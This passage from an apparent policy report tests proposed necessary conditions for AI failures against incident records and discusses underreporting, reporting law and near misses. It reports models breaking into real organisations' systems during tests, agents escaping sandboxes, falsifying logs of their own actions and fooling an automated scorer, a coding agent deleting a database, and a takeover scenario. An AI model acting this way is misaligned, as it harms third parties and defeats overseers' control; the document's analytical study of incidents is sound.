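AI failures can be coded in the same way, at least on a small scale. The coding below is an illustration, not a finding, because the eight cases are not a random sample and the codes are one coder's reading of the public record. Three of the cases appeared earlier in this report: the Uber crash, the Hugging Face intrusion, and the attack on a software project during the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) test.

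Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, divided people's yearly income evenly into fortnights and demanded that they repay welfare when the result did not match the income they had reported. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this method did not comply with the law. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

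In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model to select claims for officials to check. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back, often over small mistakes. A legal adviser at the authority objected in writing in 2017, but the practice continued. Many accusations came from investigations of whole groups of parents, and it is unclear how many began with the model.

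In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software incorrectly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and adding to her serious injuries.

The last two cases have no official findings. In one, a coding agent on Replit's platform deleted a database, though the owner later recovered the data. In the other, a 14-year-old died after talking to a companion chatbot. The child's mother sued, but the lawsuit ended in a settlement, so no court established the facts.

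The table codes four of the conditions proposed by accident theory, using the wording given earlier. In the two benefits cases, the harm went on for years, so an ignored warning counts if it came at least a month before some of the harm.

| Case | Level of harm | Ignored warning | Interacting faults that nobody could explain in time | AI system could act without approval | AI system had a goal nobody gave it |
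|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Serious | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Lesser | Present | Present | Present | Unknown |
| AISI test | Near miss | Unknown | Present | Present | Absent |
| Robodebt | Serious | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Serious | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cruise collision | Serious | Unknown | Present | Present | Absent |
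| Replit deletion | Lesser | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Unknown |
| Chatbot death | Serious | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Unknown |
| Counterexamples | | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The claim that an AI system needs a goal of its own has the most counterexamples, with five. Resolving the three unknowns in that column could not make it true. The two benefits cases are counterexamples to the claim about interacting faults, because someone inside each government had explained the problem in writing while there was still time to prevent much of the harm. An administrative failure that lasts for years gives people far longer to understand it than a car crash does.

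Lack of human approval fails as a necessary condition because of one case, in which Dutch officials decided whose benefits to stop and so approved the harmful action. But a coder could instead treat the model's selection of a family as the harmful action, which no person approved. The condition would then be present in all eight cases. Even that result would mean little, because driverless cars and chatbots act without a person's approval on millions of occasions when nobody gets hurt.

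Ignored warnings are the only condition without a counterexample, but whether they were present is unknown in four of the eight cases. For instance, it is unclear whether anyone at AISI had warned in writing that open internet access was no longer safe. Consistency is 4/4, or 1, if the unknowns are left out and 4/8, or 0.5, if they are counted as absent.

A single unknown case could decide whether the claim holds. If we learned that there were ignored warnings at AISI, Replit and the chatbot company, only Cruise would remain unknown. If somebody at Cruise had written a memo warning that cars might pull over with a person underneath, the consistency would be 1 and the claim would pass the strict test. If nobody had, the consistency would be 7/8, or 0.875, which fails the strict test and is also below the 0.9 that QCA researchers usually accept. Even if each of the four unknown cases has an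 80% chance of having had an ignored warning, the chance that all four did is only 41%.

The known warnings also come from the cases investigators examined most thoroughly. The Royal Commission could demand internal documents, but nobody has published a similar search of Replit's files. We may simply be finding warnings wherever somebody had the power to look.

Robodebt used a fixed formula and learned nothing from data, so it probably isn't AI under the EU's definition. Dropping it wouldn't change the verdict on any condition, because the Dutch case is still a counterexample to the claim about interacting faults. None of the eight cases was a catastrophe.

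### What the safe runs add

All eight cases are failures, but an AI company's logs also record runs that ended safely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Even the worst incident, in which Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, was far from a catastrophe.

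The six runs had a lot in common:

- Claude had to find a hidden piece of data by hacking into another machine.
- Its instructions said that it had no internet access.
- They did not limit where it could look.
- A mistake in the setup had left a connection open.
- The same outside partner had provided the test environment.
- The safeguards that Anthropic gives its customers' models were off.

An analyst who saw only these six runs would find six candidate conditions, each with a consistency of 1. But Anthropic also says that models in most of its hacking tests are told they have no internet access. If 95% of all runs contained that instruction and it had no effect, there would still be a 74% chance that all six contained it. The six runs are also not independent, because four of them were runs of the same test and attacked the same organisation. Counting those four as one case leaves three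 cases and raises the chance to 86%.

A rare feature would be much more informative. If only 1% of runs had it, three unrelated cases would all share it by chance about one time in a million. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the other 141,000 runs had each of the six features, so we can't tell which are rare.

This kind of incident must require some internet connection, since Claude could not otherwise have reached a company's systems from inside the test. We can infer this from how the attack worked, without statistics. The connection need not be accidental. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in AISI's test, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. OpenAI's agents were given no connection, either by accident or on purpose, and made their own by exploiting a flaw.

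The runs also contain counterexamples to the idea that Claude attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated. In all four runs against the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated. In July, Anthropic took those statements largely at face value, but by September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. A careful coder would therefore have to change the code for Mythos 5's belief that the systems were simulated from "present" to "unknown".

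Reviewing logs can also suggest conditions to test in re-runs. One of the models, which was an unreleased research model, started looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. Anthropic repeated that part of the run with new instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Having no way to quit was therefore probably a but-for cause of that attack. It may also have mattered in another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

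Anthropic found that other incident only in August, because its first search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. The discovery brought the total to seven runs and showed that a run can look safe simply because nobody has noticed the failure.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents as severe as these. Dividing the seven runs by that total gives a rate of about one in 69 million, which makes the failure look nearly 3,000 times rarer than it did in July. The rate fell because the new total included a huge number of runs in which Claude had little or no opportunity to attack anyone, not because Claude had become safer.

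The right denominator is the number of runs in which Claude could have reached a real system. To find out which shared features matter, Anthropic could code a random sample of 300 safe runs from that group. That would be enough to estimate how common each feature is to within about six percentage points.

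## What the record leaves out

Anthropic could search its past test runs for break-ins because it had kept the transcripts. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company can run such a search, so researchers depend on what reaches the press, a court or a regulator. That record omits many incidents, nearly all the occasions when nothing went wrong, and most of the detail about causes. It also contains no clear catastrophe. These gaps distort, in different ways, any test of whether a condition is necessary for a catastrophic failure.

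### Incidents that nobody reports

A single incident that lacked a condition disproves the claim that the condition is necessary. Underreporting can hide such a counterexample but can't create one, so a false claim may go unrefuted because the relevant incident is missing from the record. Consistency scores can move up or down, depending on whether incidents with or without the condition go unreported more often.

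The largest AI incident databases rely on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harm that is slow or spread across many people. Features of dramatic failures, such as a single identifiable victim, may therefore look more universal than they are.

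Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to measure how many incidents the news misses. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for late news coverage barely raised the correlation. When Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the database's count rose slightly because the press was paying attention. Many of the missing collisions were probably minor, but even a minor collision can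 be a counterexample to a claim about all AI incidents.

Company filings are a possible second source, since companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors about events that matter to them. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and checked what each company filed over the following 12 months. The filings mentioned only seven of the 307 incidents (2.3%), four in specific terms and three through a directly related legal consequence. For 278 others, the company gave only general warnings about AI, and for the remaining 22, Chincholikar and Chawla found nothing related.

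The companies may not have broken any rule, because no US law at the time specifically required them to tell investors about AI incidents. Most of the seven disclosures concerned events that had cost money or led to legal action, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. Severity made no detectable difference to disclosure, and only two of the 42 most severe incidents were disclosed. An analyst who relied on filings might conclude that AI failures require a large loss or a legal dispute, when these were the reasons companies disclosed the failures.

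Because the study began with public incidents, it cannot show how many incidents never became public. It also had to leave out 243 incidents at private companies.

Other incidents come to light late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but anyone who finished collecting cases in August would have missed the breach. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mentions a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website and which Reuters tied to OpenAI months later. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its reports, though their model implies a median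 of only about 17. Delays matter most for the newest systems, which have had the least time to produce a publicly known counterexample.

Some incidents may never come to light because neither the developer nor the victim notices them. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A company with weaker monitoring might not have noticed the intrusion, and the incident could then be missing from every source.

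### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the current duties are narrow, and some have not started. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission had expected this duty to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU published amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply, because they determine which systems it covers.

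Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two duties go to different authorities and that nobody has to combine or publish them. The omnibus centralises part of this reporting. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will supervise systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive some of the serious incident reports.

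In the United States, three states have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. All three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

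The definition has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no injury, but all of the following must be true:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring
- this happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour
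- the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The definition suggests how they reached that view. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the three harm categories, and Arnold and Llerena found every element of the fourth category doubtful. They thought the risk of catastrophe would be the hardest to establish, because the damage was limited and far removed from mass injury.

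Some of the evidence emerged only in late August, when the outside investigators reported that agents had added false entries to the record of their own actions. This strengthens the case that the models were deceptive. A company may be unable to tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until somebody investigates it, yet under these laws the answer determines whether the company has to report it. Arnold and Llerena had already identified this problem in July. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

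### When reporting depends on the condition

Incident records are most misleading when the factor under test affects whether anyone reports an incident. Take the earlier claim that a waterworks can have a chlorine overdose only if its AI system has free control, meaning it can set the dose without a person's approval. Suppose the claim is false, and 20 of 100 overdoses happened after a person had approved the dose. Journalists often report an overdose as an AI failure when the system acted alone, but when a person approved the dose, the waterworks usually blames that person and hardly anyone records an AI incident.

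| | Free control | A person approved the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Overdoses that happened | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that one enters the record as an AI incident | 50% | 2% |
| Expected number in the record | 40 | 0.4 |

There is a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) that none of the 20 counterexamples enters the record. A researcher would then probably see about 40 overdoses, all with free control, and calculate a 95% upper bound of 7% on the share of overdoses without it, although the true share is 20%.

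A researcher who knew the reporting rates could correct the bound. If $q'$ is the share of recorded cases that lack the condition, $r_1$ the reporting rate for cases that have it and $r_0$ the rate for cases that lack it, then the share among all cases is

$$q = \frac{q' r_1}{q' r_1 + (1-q')\, r_0}$$

With these rates, a bound of 7% for recorded cases becomes a bound of 66% for all cases, so the 40 cases support the claim only weakly. If $r_0$ were zero, no number of recorded cases would support it.

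The state laws come close to this extreme. Under their definition, an incident that causes no harm is reportable only if the model deceived its developer. If companies follow the law exactly and a researcher later studies every harmless incident they had to report, all of them will involve deception, even if most dangerous near misses at AI companies involve none.

### Occasions on which nothing went wrong

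Missing safe cases cannot hide a counterexample, but they can make a trivial condition look like an important shared cause.

Incident records leave out how much AI is used, a gap that Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may have reported more of the harm, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. A count of harms alone does not show which explanation is correct. In hiring, for example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI has influenced.

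Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators collect data on both crashes and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues had California mileage for December 2020 to November 2024, when test cars drove 23.4 million miles autonomously. The AI Incident Database recorded 39 self-driving incidents in that period, or about 1.7 per million miles. The rate is rough because some of the incidents happened outside California. The monthly incident count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

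Even good mileage data only partly solves the problem, because a total does not show how many of the safe miles the cars drove at night or in heavy rain.

In healthcare it is not even clear what to count. Santoro lists three candidates: every AI output, every recommendation to which a clinician responds, and every patient visit with an active AI system. Suppose that AI contributes to ten serious misdiagnoses at a hospital in a year, and that in all ten a clinician had responded to an AI recommendation. The hospital's systems produce two million outputs a year, and clinicians respond to 50,000 of them, or 2.5%. If we use outputs as the baseline, it is almost impossible for all ten cases to share this feature by chance. But if we use visits, and clinicians respond to at least one recommendation in 90% of them, the chance is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Visits are the better baseline here because a misdiagnosis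 happens to a patient during a visit, and most outputs are produced in the background, where no clinician could have responded.

Counting the failures can be just as hard. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries described two conversations and the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the increase probably came from a few entries that each covered many people, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A researcher who finds a condition in "all 12 incidents" may have checked a handful of individual cases and a few summaries of many.

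### Causes that only the developer knows

An incident report can omit the facts needed to test whether a proposed condition is necessary. When OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Arnold and Llerena listed facts that were not yet public, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Each of these facts bears on a condition proposed by accident theory, and at first only OpenAI could supply them.

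Mandatory reports may not include causes either. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's law requires the same four, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. A company could provide all of them without mentioning a cause. The California reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers will mainly see anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027.

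Missing detail can distort a test of necessity in either direction, depending on how researchers treat reports that don't mention the condition. Investigators tend to write down what they found more often than what they looked for and did not find. Suppose a condition was present in 16 of 20 incidents and absent in four. Reports mention it in 12 of the 16 incidents that had it, and each of the other four incidents has a 10% chance of a report confirming that the condition was absent. There is then a 66% chance that no report confirms an absence, which leaves 12 incidents marked present and eight unknown. If researchers drop the unknowns, consistency is 1 and the false claim that the condition is necessary passes. If they treat the unknowns as absent, consistency is 0.6, below the true figure of 0.8.

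The reports support only a range, from 0.6 to 1. Collecting more reports of the same kind would not narrow it, because about the same share would omit the relevant information.

### How severe the recorded incidents are

Catastrophes are the most important gap in the record and the hardest to fill. Abraham and colleagues looked at severity ratings for 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to early 2025. Thirty-three were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% fell in the lowest two levels.

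The ratings behind this figure measured impact on national security, so it doesn't show that nearly all the incidents did little harm. Abraham and colleagues warn that the ratings are a poor guide to physical harm, and note that neither the 2018 Uber crash nor a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 was rated severe. Neither crash was among the three incidents rated "substantial", but a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software was. A researcher who tested a condition only on incidents rated substantial or worse would therefore include those allegations and leave out both fatal crashes.

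A scale based on injuries would fix that mistake, but it would not add any catastrophes to the record, and a record without catastrophes cannot contradict any claim about what they require. Less severe incidents may still help. Abraham and colleagues suggest that every serious incident may have less severe antecedents, and that responding to these could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Whether near misses resemble disasters

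The idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back at least to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing enough small accidents would prevent the large ones.

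Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records have not been found. The ratio also applied only to *similar* accidents, which later users often forgot. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken its low rate of personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and refinery explosions have different causes, so a drop in slips was weak evidence about the risk of an explosion. A large collection of chatbot errors may be equally uninformative about an AI system that could kill thousands of people.

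A near miss is better evidence when it follows the same sequence of events as a disaster but stops before the end. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake 18 months later, after the same kind of valve stuck. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and its operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes, while at Three Mile Island it took more than two hours. Those differences determined how much damage followed.

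Near misses can mislead anyone who treats them as small disasters. Suppose a waterworks has had ten near misses, and an attentive supervisor stopped the pump each time. Anyone who mechanically listed the conditions present in all ten would count attentive supervision as necessary for an overdose. Near misses also cannot show what would have happened after the point of rescue. They are most useful for finding conditions that come before the rescue, such as a pump that can release a harmful dose.

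The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses near misses more precisely. Since 1979 its engineers have used a model of each plant to calculate, given what failed in an incident, the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. An incident usually counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

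If near misses are independent and number $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of becoming a disaster, the chance that at least one would have done so is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Ten near misses as serious as the one in 2002 would give a 5.8% chance of at least one damaged reactor core. Engineers can learn about a disaster this way before it happens, but only because they already know the plant's safeguards and have estimated how often each one fails. The method covers only the routes to disaster that someone has listed, so it cannot show that an unlisted route lacks a supposedly necessary condition. No comparable model exists for AI agents. In July 2026, agents found new ways out of their test environment soon after OpenAI had closed the old ones.

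In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz considered how much an organisation can learn from such events. They advised treating what happened as one of many things that could have happened, and studying near misses and simulated histories alongside it. They also warned that near misses are ambiguous, since a near-collision between two aircraft can be taken to show either how close they came to disaster or that the safeguards worked. Re-running an AI incident can resolve some of this ambiguity, though researchers have to simulate anything past the point where the original incident stopped.

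Judgements of the Hugging Face intrusion differ widely. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote afterwards that compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was struck by the scale of the operation, the agents' cooperation and their willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group. She argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. It could then recruit more capable models, weaken the company's security and eventually gain control of its AI development, by which time governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems.

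Cotra's "halfway" describes how alarming the behaviour was. It is not a conditional probability like the 6 in 1,000 at Davis-Besse, and nobody has calculated one. A less alarming reading is that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test and were not seeking power beyond that. Cotra accepts that they made little effort to hide from people, because they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, but she argues that they could easily have hidden if they had tried.

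If Cotra is right, the intrusion already had several of the conditions for a takeover and lacked others, including sustained concealment from human staff. That would be a reason to watch for concealment in later incidents. But the intrusion cannot show that concealment is necessary, because no takeover has happened, with or without concealment. Agents might gain control openly if people gave them enough authority.

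### Outcomes that nobody survives to record

The worst outcomes may also be missing from history because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that people can only study a past that left survivors. The historical record may therefore make the world look safer than it is.

Suppose that in any period a catastrophe happens with probability $p$, and that humanity survives a catastrophe with probability $s$. Among worlds that still have people in them at the end of the period, the share whose people have just lived through a catastrophe is

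$$\frac{ps}{1 - p + ps}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $s$ is 1%, the share is about 0.1%. Survivors who simply counted catastrophes would think them about 90 times rarer than they are. If $s$ is 90%, the share is 9.1%, and the error is small.

Critics, including the researcher Jessica Taylor, reply that survivors should count their own survival as evidence. If catastrophes leave no survivors, humanity's chance of surviving 50 periods is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, when the risk is 10% per period, and $0.999^{50}$, or 95%, when the risk is 0.1%. Survival is therefore about 185 times as likely in the safer world. Someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should, after surviving 50 periods, be more than 99% confident of living in the safer one.

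The same reasoning works when some catastrophes leave survivors. If humanity has lived through $k$ catastrophes in $n$ periods, the probability of that history is proportional to

$$(ps)^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The factor $s^k$ does not depend on $p$, so it cancels when we compare different values of $p$. Survivors who count their survival as evidence therefore reach the same estimate as somebody who was never in danger.

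Supporters and critics of the shadow argument disagree about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence that catastrophes are rare. Supporters say that nobody could ever have observed their own extinction, so survivors should not be surprised to be alive. Critics compare this to a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome either, but it would be sensible to suspect that the squad had meant to miss. The critics seem to be right, provided that the chance of surviving a catastrophe does not depend on how common catastrophes are.

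The dispute has limited importance for AI. A catastrophe that killed millions would leave billions of people to record it, so $s$ would be close to 1 and the shadow would be faint. The shadow would hide a counterexample to a claim of necessity only if that counterexample had killed everyone. The short history of advanced AI limits the record more. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be a 59% chance of going five years without one.

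### Proposals for a fuller record

Most proposals begin with near misses. GovAI recommends requiring companies to report them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. These reports would include counterexamples that the current thresholds exclude, including failures without deception. But evaluators have found that models routinely try to cheat on hard tests, and a law that covered every attempt would produce more reports than a small agency could handle. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or expose a failure of safety measures. They would also let companies report less urgent events periodically.

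*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and compares those run by regulators with those run by other agencies. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a well-known example of the second kind, so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their own regulator. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns against using that number to measure how often problems occur. A similar system for AI would be good at finding counterexamples to proposed necessary conditions, but it would not supply the denominator needed to calculate failure rates.

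Pilots also have a reason to report, because the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly describe it, though not for accidents or crimes. GovAI proposes testing similar "safe harbours" for AI companies, and Abraham and colleagues suggest liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. If the protection is broad, however, a victim may be unable to recover damages, and a careless company could report a failure mainly to avoid punishment. Limiting the protection to events that harmed nobody would reduce both problems, but companies would have less reason to be candid about serious incidents.

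GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, which would help with the missing detail about causes. Keeping everything forever would be expensive, and transcripts can contain users' private conversations and trade secrets. A developer could instead keep full logs for flagged incidents and a random sample of ordinary runs. The sample would provide the comparison group that almost every study of AI incidents has lacked, at a small fraction of the cost of storing everything.

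Independent investigations would produce the best evidence about individual cases, and GovAI would require them for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. These investigations take months of expert work and need access to material that companies want to protect. If investigators examine only the most alarming cases, they will repeat the problem with the Chinese accident reports, where the worst accidents probably also got the most thorough investigations. They could check for this by also investigating a few near misses chosen at random.

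Measures that make reporting less risky for companies can also make the reports less useful. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, which protects those that uncover their own problems. But to test whether a condition is necessary, researchers need to know which conditions occurred together in each case. If a summary reports only that 12 of 20 incidents involved a missing safeguard and 15 involved an ignored warning, readers can't tell whether any incident had neither. A regulator could release an anonymised record of each incident, although people might still recognise a famous one from its details.

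In December 2025 the non-profit Future Society called for a national AI incident database in the United States, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that several other organisations have supported the idea. If its forms had a field for marking each suspected condition as present, absent or unknown, researchers would no longer have to guess whether a condition that a report doesn't mention was absent. This would add little work to each report, but somebody would still have to check the answers, since a company that had ignored a warning would have a reason to choose "unknown".
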